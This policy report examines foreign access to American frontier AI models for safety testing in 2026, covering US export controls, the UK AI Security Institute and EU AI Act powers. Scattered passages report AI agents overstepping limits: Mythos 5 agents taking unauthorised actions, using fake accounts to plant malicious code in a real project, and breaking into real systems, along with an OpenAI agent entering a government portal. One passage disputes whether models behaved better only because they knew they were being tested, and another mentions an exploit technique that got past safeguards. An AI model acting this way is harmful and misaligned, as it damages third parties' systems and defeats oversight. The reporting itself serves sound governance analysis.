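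Anthropic later found that all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but other researchers with the Amazon report could check it. The test covered only the reported technique. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, so the government had some reason to worry about what a better technique might unlock.

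The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick wrote again to allow a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these partners and of Anthropic, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in that letter. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day.

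By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. It also promised to give designated US agencies expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for government research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly on access by foreign nationals.

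Some foreign users of Mythos 5 were still waiting to regain access on 30 June. Anthropic had restored it to a set of American organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government on extending it to other partners, including international ones, even though the licence requirement no longer applied. The episode also affected ENISA's negotiations for access.

As written, the directive would have covered foreign evaluators as well as customers. AISI had finished its pre-launch work on Fable 5, but Anthropic would have needed a licence before AISI could test the model again. The same would have applied to a British researcher on a temporary visa at an American evaluator such as METR. Prior testing gave Anthropic little protection. The American and British governments had both reviewed the model before launch, but the American government still shut it down three days after launch.

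### Whether a prompt from abroad is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires export licences only for particular items, destinations, users or uses. It can also notify a company, through a confidential "is informed" letter, that the company now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Anthropic received this kind of letter.

Export rules can also apply when nothing leaves the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, this counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that foreign persons include individuals who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and entities incorporated elsewhere. The rule could therefore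 cover an engineer from India who works on model weights in San Francisco, or a visiting team from a foreign government's institute.

It is much less clear that using a model counts as receiving its technology. Someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website. It also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress that would let BIS regulate remote access. Congress would have less reason to pass the bill if BIS already had that power.

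The government's best reply is that access could slowly transfer the technology through distillation. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of software that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. BIS also explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. By this reasoning, the mere possibility of distillation would not count as a release.

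A second theory treats some of a model's answers as controlled technology. If Fable 5 gave a foreigner information needed to build a controlled item, that answer might be the export. The Harvard essay credits this idea to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein but doubts that it fits the letter, which covered whole models and did not identify any controlled items their answers would help build. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the government's legal authority "plausible" but the facts unclear. Mayer Brown called it novel and thought a worldwide licence requirement was unprecedented under a rule about military intelligence in particular countries.

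Members of Congress also asked, in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The department lifted the controls a week later, leaving the directive's legality unresolved.

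Whether export controls apply depends on the kind of access an evaluator gets. The government's case is strongest when a developer gives a foreign institute a copy of the weights, which is probably a release because the weights are the technology itself. White-box testing through an interface falls between that and prompting, where the developer's case is strongest. Even if the weights stay on the developer's servers, activations and gradients reveal more about how the model works than its answers do. Technical documents could also count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or run a controlled item.

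A developer that lets a foreign evaluator test an unreleased model would also lack a defence that Anthropic might have used for Fable 5. Export rules exempt widely disseminated software. This exemption might protect a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it would not cover a model that only a few testers have seen. The legal argument for admitting a foreign evaluator is therefore weaker before release, when the test is most useful.

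### The arguments over the controls

The government's first argument for the 30-day preview is that it gives defenders a head start. A model that finds holes in software can help defenders close them or attackers use them, and repairs take weeks. If American agencies and companies get the model first, they can patch their systems before others start looking for the same holes. The order of 2 June directs agencies to strengthen military and civilian networks, organise the repair of vulnerabilities, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools.

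Another part of the case is that Russian or Chinese intelligence services could use a powerful cyber model, and a company can't easily tell a foreign intelligence officer from an ordinary foreign customer. Mayer Brown questioned the legal basis but accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government's concern some basis in fact. Christakis (2026) argued in *The Anthropic episode* that the directive may have been a disproportionate response to a real security problem, but that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies.

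This case is stronger for customers than for evaluators. A government institute has few users, all known to the developer, and it can find faults in the safeguards that protect everyone, including Americans. One stolen login at an institute with a helpful-only version might be more useful to a spy than thousands of ordinary accounts, which is a reason to require good security from the institute. A blanket rule based on nationality would restrict institutes regardless of how secure they are.

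An ally that waits also stays exposed for longer, since British and American hospitals use much of the same software. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies whose cyber capabilities had suffered from the loss of the two models.

Critics object most strongly to secrecy. RUSI contrasts the American order with the EU AI Act, whose access provisions are public. Under the order, a classified threshold determines which models the government sees first, and outsiders cannot check how officials apply it. Secrecy is easy to justify for test questions, but harder to justify when it keeps a foreign government from knowing whether its institute counts as a trusted partner or how it could become one.

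CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, objected that the government had reviewed Fable 5 before launch, then disabled it within a day of a company's complaint by using a mechanism designed for foreign adversaries. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow weakness in its safeguards, no frontier developer could release anything. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

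Critics also warn that allies will look for other suppliers. RUSI mentions the European Commission's plans for technological sovereignty and a British industry group, including BAE Systems and Babcock, that intends to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Poorer countries may prefer open models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

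None of these projects proves that the directive drove anyone away. Governments had begun seeking independence in AI before the directive, and the controls lasted only 18 days. Customers can also switch to another model much more easily than evaluators can. If AISI loses access to an OpenAI model, it can't learn what that model can do by testing a Chinese one. Even if Britain built its own model, it would still need to know whether the American one would help someone attack its power grid.

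### OpenAI's proposal and its practice

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed the order. The plan proposed that Congress require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. If it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Anthropic, by contrast, accepts that the government should be able to block a release.

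OpenAI wanted companies to remain free to share models with trusted third-party evaluators "before or alongside CAISI review". It argued that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise rather than one gatekeeper. It also suggested that the network of national AI safety institutes could help develop shared methods, and cited American companies' partnerships with AISI as an example of international coordination. If "trusted third-party evaluators" include foreign governments, which OpenAI did not specify, the proposal would allow a foreign institute to start testing before CAISI or at the same time. OpenAI still supported some limits on what American companies may send abroad, and asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips.

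The US government can limit who gets access to a model by asking the developer, even without a law. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and it told the government who they were. Mayer Brown quotes the company as calling this a "short-term step" on the way to wider release. The request concerned customers, and OpenAI had not promised to refuse such requests. But an evaluator in London could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI would also comply if Washington asked it to keep a model from foreign testers, as the White House later did with British testers.

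## Voluntary access for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-documented case of a foreign government body that American developers allow to test their models before release. Its record is the closest available evidence of what those developers will do for a foreign government when no law compels them.

### From pledge to practice

Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, argued that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that developers wanted to know how long the institute's tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. In April, several months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most leading companies had yet to let the institute test a model before release. The Bletchley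 pledge was not binding, so the institute had to negotiate with each company.

The talks led Anthropic to let the institute test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet later that year, and OpenAI to let it test o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The institute and its American counterpart jointly tested both models' biological, cyber and software development skills. Both companies gave access before release, but the two institutes published their findings on Sonnet about four weeks after its launch and on o1 about two weeks after. Publication after launch therefore doesn't show that testing took place after launch, which matters when interpreting the results that AISI published in December 2026.

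AISI's total of 30 models by the end of 2025 is a less useful measure because it doesn't show how many of them developers handed over before release.

Access had become deeper by then, at least at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), the company said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations unavailable to the public, and internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and data from the company's classifiers while they looked for ways past the protections. Despite this access, AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year.

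AISI also has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It describes its latest agreement with Google DeepMind as a memorandum of understanding on research. Such memoranda usually record what both sides intend to do but give neither a right to sue. A developer can cooperate on research and still withhold a particular model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the models after it

The Star reported that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to AISI for safety testing, and to no other government organisation outside the United States. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, so it had probably started work before the announcement. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small company network with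 weak defences. AISI concluded that the model could exploit poorly secured systems and advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep proper logs (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*).

A month later AISI reported on a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before, in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Anthropic had therefore given AISI access again after the first results came out. Testing a later version is useful because a tester who sees only one early version may underestimate what the developer eventually deploys.

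OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. AISI tested the model's safeguards as well as its cyber skills (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The table lists the main tests of American models in 2026, including those from the autumn.

| Model | Timing | What AISI tested | Access reported |
|---|---|---|---|
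| Claude Mythos Preview | Results in April, six days after the announcement | Simulated cyberattacks | Agent runs on a model not on general sale |
| Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | Results in May | Two simulated networks | Agent runs on a model not on general sale |
| GPT-5.5 | Before release | Cyber skills and safeguards | OpenAI's limit for all outside testers was a helpful-only or base model |
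| Claude Fable 5 | In the weeks before its June launch | Safeguards | Not specified |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July, after its launch to selected partners | Simulated cyberattacks | Cyber safeguards off, internet access on |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before its September release; further results in December | Cyberattacks, in the December results | Cyber safeguards off, in the December results |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not tested before its September launch | – | None before launch |
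| GPT-6.2 Astra | Results in December, two weeks after launch | Simulated cyberattacks | Cyber safeguards off |

All the reported tests fall within black-box access, though often with protections removed that ordinary customers can't switch off.

### Why developers let AISI in

Developers give AISI access partly because it has the expertise and money to test their models. Its staff include senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a developer's engineers can spend less time explaining how to run a model. Bloomberg has called AISI the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. Britain gave its predecessor, a taskforce, an initial £100 million in 2023.

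AISI can also draw on expertise that a private evaluator would struggle to hire. It consults the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, when designing its simulated networks. Help Net Security reported that the NCSC helped review the Zero Energy network's security architecture and that the American company SpecterOps helped build the network. AISI can thus give the developer a view of its model from people who defend real government networks.

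Developers have used the findings. According to Ticong, Anthropic said that government testers' results had led it to change its defences. The tests of Mythos Preview also helped Anthropic publicly, because opinions on the model ranged from a real turning point to marketing hype, and the company's own claims were unlikely to settle the argument. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the blogger Zvi quotes Logan Graham, the head of Project Glasswing, who welcomed evaluations by AISI and the security company XBOW because they "confirm what we've been seeing internally".

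Voluntary access is less risky for the developer because AISI has no legal power over it. AISI can't fine a company or block a launch, so the worst it can do is publish something embarrassing or warn ministers. It did embarrass Anthropic in August, when it reported unauthorised actions by AI agents, most of them running on Mythos 5. The two kept working together on the case. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that on 23 October they published a review of how Mythos 5 had tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. They disagreed in public about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Anthropic was evidently willing to keep working with a foreign tester that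 didn't simply endorse its account.

Britain's security ties with Washington also helped. The two countries share intelligence, and their AI institutes had tested models together since 2024. A developer could reasonably assume that American officials would not object to a British test, so in the model of the developer's decision, the expected penalty from its home government, S, was close to zero.

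AISI has had all these advantages at once, so its record can't show which mattered most. Its lack of legal power is also a disadvantage, because a developer can lawfully refuse it access, or grant access for one model and withhold it for the next.

### The missing test of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving AISI access. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI, although it had given similar American organisations access. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing a model before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

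In its announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic also said it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic gave no specific reason for leaving out AISI.

AISI could still have used Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available product built on the same underlying model. But Fable 5.1 blocks some of the sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos 5.1 allows, the work a government most wants to measure. AISI also lost the chance to check Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulation runs, down from roughly 80 per cent with Mythos 5. AISI had seen Mythos 5 misbehave in its own tests, so it was unusually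 well placed to judge whether the new model behaved better.

The restriction to American organisations doesn't fully explain the decision. Ticong points out that Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 in the same way after a US government review, yet AISI had been allowed to test it. Something else must have changed between June and September. Anthropic may have received a request from Washington, or become more cautious on its own after the Commerce Department's June directive. Or it may have wanted tighter control over cyber tests after its models broke into real systems in July, though it is unclear why this would exclude AISI and not the American organisations.

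AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missing model in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. By this standard, AISI could miss a minor update and still follow the frontier, but nobody can be sure an update is minor before testing it. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had done much better than the first.

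### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). It is therefore fairly certain that the request was made, although Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI to Bloomberg.

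The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official defended American priority by saying that the companies were American and that Washington had applied the same policy to "every new frontier model". Officials also had recent incidents to worry about. The day before Politico's story, Australian authorities had disclosed that in June an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal.

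Reports differ on what the US government had to do before AISI could begin. In some accounts it only had to test the model. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes a stricter condition, that American authorities had to deem the model secure. The official spoke of protecting American systems, which could mean waiting for repairs to vulnerable software. A test might take a few weeks, but repairing many systems could take much longer and leave AISI no time before launch. Asking AISI to wait can therefore have the same effect as refusing it access before launch, even if nobody in Washington intends that.

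It is also unclear which models the request covered. Kelly linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI had launched on 22 September. The public could already use these models when Politico published its story, so the companies couldn't stop AISI from testing them, though they could still withhold versions without safeguards.

The story came at a bad time for Britain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met Trump in New York on 22 September, and on the same trip he promoted AISI for a leading role in AI regulation and safety. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". British officials played down the effect of the request and said AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

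### When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before Politico's report and before the model's release. On 9 September, ITPro quoted a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that AISI had tested Astra "only last week", ahead of its public release. At least the last part of the test therefore took place between 31 August and 6 September, more than two weeks before Politico's story. De Zoete also told the parliamentary committee that AISI had tested Astra before release.

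But this doesn't establish that AISI tested Astra before the request, because the press accounts give only the date the request was disclosed. If the White House made the request shortly before 24 September, OpenAI had followed its usual practice with Astra, and the request couldn't have caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 at the start of the month.

The official's reference to "every new frontier model" suggests that the request was older. If so, it could explain Anthropic's decision. It would also be compatible with AISI's test of Astra if the US government had finished its own test in time. The American review of Mythos 5.1 may have taken longer, OpenAI may have gone ahead without waiting, or officials may have approached the two companies on different dates.

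Some later news reports treated the cause as settled. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that Washington's decision led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The Russian newspaper Kommersant makes the same connection in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), but dates the decision to late September. A decision made then could not have caused the withholding, since Mythos 5.1 had launched without a British test weeks earlier. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

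### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration. According to Kommersant's summary of the Telegraph's story, the restored access covers models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

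Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the change in a London speech the next day. The Telegraph credited his lobbying. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives.

The public account of the reversal comes mostly from the British side. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. It is also unclear from the reports whether the new terms would let AISI test a model at the same time as American officials or make it wait for them to finish and rely on them to work quickly.

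Neither the request nor its withdrawal was a public rule that a developer could consult. The June controls on Anthropic's models ended similarly. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department and Anthropic negotiated that resolution "outside of public view". A developer therefore has to ask officials whether it may give AISI access to a model, and the answer may be different for the next one.

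Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that anyone who relied on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. According to LBC, he planned to argue in the same speech that Britain should develop more technology itself to have a greater say over AI. That might give Britain something to bargain with, though AISI would still need access to American models.

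Whether Anthropic later shared Mythos 5.1 with AISI is unconfirmed. As of 10 September, neither side had disclosed whether it would. The October reversal concerned access before release, which came too late for Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic's partners had already been using it for nearly six weeks. The review published on 23 October doesn't show whether AISI received the model either. Anthropic replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident with three other models, but it could have done so without giving them to AISI.

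### What OpenAI provided by December

The Zero Energy results of 1 December show that OpenAI was still giving AISI special access after the dispute. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it tested those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol with their cyber safeguards disabled. Members of the public can't turn those safeguards off.

All three models were out by the time AISI published. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). AISI could have completed its runs in the two weeks after that, since the median run took less than a day. It could also have tested the model before launch and published later, as the British and American institutes did with Sonnet and o1 in 2024. The results prove that AISI had access to a version with safeguards off, but not that it had access before release.

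OpenAI ran a programme of tests before the launch. SecureBio, a private evaluator of biological risks, received access on 26 October, 22 days before the release, and delivered its final report on 13 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, without the system-level classifiers, that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. If AISI had the same window, its testing began two weeks after Narayan's announcement, and it too could have influenced the safeguards before launch.

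No Anthropic model appears in the Zero Energy results. AISI expects to test frontier models from other developers in future, which leaves open whether Anthropic had yet to provide one or AISI had started with OpenAI's. The December tests therefore provide evidence that the reversal worked for OpenAI, but they don't show whether it worked for other developers.

### Willingness and permission

A foreign evaluator gets access only if the developer is willing and the developer's home government doesn't block it. Outsiders can infer that both conditions held when AISI receives a model, but if it doesn't receive one, they can't tell which condition failed.

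The case for blaming Washington is that AISI had much the same staff and methods in September as in June, and still had no power to punish anyone. Anthropic had let AISI test Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and was still cooperating with it in October. On this view, Anthropic was willing to give AISI access throughout, and held back Mythos 5.1 because American officials objected or because it expected them to.

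But the summer had also given Anthropic its own reasons to limit a foreign tester's access. Its models had broken into real systems during tests, it had paused some external cyber evaluations, and AISI had just published an unflattering report on Mythos 5. Those events could have led it to share less even without a request from the White House. OpenAI's decision to share Astra doesn't rule this out, because Anthropic had already been through the June directive and a dispute with the Defense Department, and the same request might have worried it more.

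The companies' silence does little to show which of these explanations is right. Anthropic might have kept quiet to avoid embarrassing the White House if it had wanted to share Mythos 5.1, or to avoid offending the British government if it had been reluctant. OpenAI's refusal to comment likewise doesn't show whether it accepted or resisted the request.

The date of the request would help explain why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 before launch, since a request made after 1 September can't have been the reason. Anthropic's handling of its next major model would also help, now that the US government has reportedly withdrawn its objection. If AISI tests that model before release, this would suggest that the objection had been the obstacle. If Anthropic leaves AISI out again, its own reluctance becomes a better explanation, although officials could also have made another private request.

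Even then the distinction wouldn't be perfectly sharp. The White House reportedly made a request, and none of the press accounts mentions a legal order. Anthropic could have given AISI the model and accepted the consequences. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, an article on the Greek news site Enikos.gr relaying Politico, described a choice between withholding models from AISI and risking the White House's displeasure. A company may sincerely want a British test, but not enough to quarrel with the government that licenses its exports and buys its products.

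Some British politicians have pressed Burnham to regulate American developers more strictly. A law could give AISI the right to test models sold in Britain, so that a developer would face a penalty there as well as in the United States. But companies would then be more reluctant to give AISI access, because they would be showing unreleased models to a body that could act against them.

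## What developers give the European Union, by request and by law

The European Union already has the kind of law those British politicians want. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, test the developer's model, request changes and impose fines. AISI cannot compel any of this. But the Act may not cover a model still in development, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September through negotiation.

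### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's mildest power is in Article 91. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the Commission can require a developer to supply documents and any other information needed to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 covers all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", those that could cause large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks or by escaping human control. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

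The weakness of documents is that the developer wrote them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have helped. This choice is cautious because it makes the model look more dangerous. But another developer might count refusals as failures, and a regulator that compared the two scores would learn little. With access to both models, the regulator could give them the same test and score them the same way.

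The European Commission's *Article 92* page, which reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a model. The first is to check compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, and the office doesn't have to find that information insufficient first. In either case, it must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may choose to discuss internal tests and safeguards with the developer before it requests access.

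The Act mentions access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more specific. The Commission can ask for the weights, for access to the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer can't comply with a connection too slow to be useful. And it can make the developer switch off logging of the Commission's activity.

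This is white-box access, far deeper than anything AISI is reported to have received. Security researchers also rate this kind of access as the most useful to a thief, and a developer would find it harder to notice attempted distillation with the logs off. The regulation therefore requires the Commission's outside experts to protect confidential information and maintain security protocols.

When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Private evaluators have learned to test frontier models largely by working with the developers, so the rule could count against some of the most experienced candidates. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) already described the pool of qualified independent evaluators as very small.

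The AI Office has few specialists of its own. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. AISI, which has no rules to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff. On 31 July the Commission announced another 38 people for the office, according to the Associated Press story *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, carried by KIRO 7.

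Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation measures if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding before closing the matter.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He gives a maximum of 1 per cent for refusing access to a model, but the European Commission's *Article 101* page lists refusal among the offences with the 3 per cent limit. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must show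 the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What the Code of Practice promises outside testers

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Christoph, and Meta has not. The Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories and that other developers can expect more requests for information.

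According to the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 index, the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. A signatory is exempt if the model has already been shown to be comparably safe, or if it made reasonable efforts but couldn't find an evaluator. Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, gradients, log-probabilities, written reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also provide enough time, money, computing power and technical help, along with information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results. They may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

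Developers' reported practice falls short of those examples. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are bound by the Code, yet neither reported giving any outside tester access to activations or gradients in 2026. They may consider prompting adequate for these tests. The Code offers the deeper forms of access only as examples, so the AI Office would have to decide whether the developers are right. Anthropic says its external evaluations use settings that prevent data storage, which matches the Code. OpenAI offers this only when technically feasible, which seems to be less than the Code requires.

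The exception for comparably safe models could also cover many updates. A developer would decide that an update was as safe as its predecessor before any outsider had tested it, even though AISI found a later version of Mythos Preview much more capable than the first. A signatory can also satisfy the Code by hiring a private American firm, so signing does not make the AI Office or ENISA one of its testers. Developers can use outside testers without signing, as Meta did for Muse Spark.

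### Whether the Act reaches an unreleased model

The main obstacle for a European evaluator is the Act's definition of a "general-purpose AI model". Article 3(63), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 92 gives the Commission access to general-purpose AI models. Read literally, the two provisions give the Commission no right to test a model in the weeks before its launch, when AISI has often been allowed to test models on request.

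Other rules involve the Commission earlier. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The July regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. The Commission may therefore know that a model is coming, and could block its European launch in an extreme case, without having a clear right to test it. A developer that wanted to avoid a delay might agree to a test anyway.

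The scope of the exemption became a practical question after AI agents under test broke into other organisations' systems over the summer. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market, not those in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with the AI platform Hugging Face.

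The official conceded that the rules don't cover a model that stays in its test environment, which is the point that matters most to evaluators. The answer on escaped models is harder to reconcile with the definition, which depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market. A developer hasn't done that when its agent breaks into a company. The Commission might argue that the developer is no longer using such a model only for research.

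The Commission has a second argument that doesn't depend on the escape. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This is consistent with *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek, which describes Article 55 as including risks connected with the development of models. But that duty only helps the Commission if it can identify a model that meets the definition, such as one the developer later released. The official's broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico.

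Once a model is on the market, the AI Office might use Article 92 to learn more about it than the commercial product reveals. For example, if the Office obtained employee-level access to the model behind Claude Fable 5.1, it could presumably measure much of what the restricted Mythos 5.1 can do, since the two share that model. Anthropic could object that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are separate models and that it has never offered Mythos 5.1 in Europe.

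### How ENISA got Mythos 5

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, and European politicians soon wanted ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to have access to it. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to ask for access, according to the French site Clubic. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice.

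According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), Anthropic offered access in late May, after lobbying by the EU. Clubic reports that the two sides agreed in principle in June. They then spent months arguing about the type and scope of access, and American restrictions on foreign users complicated the talks. On 10 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was "testing it now". ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier.

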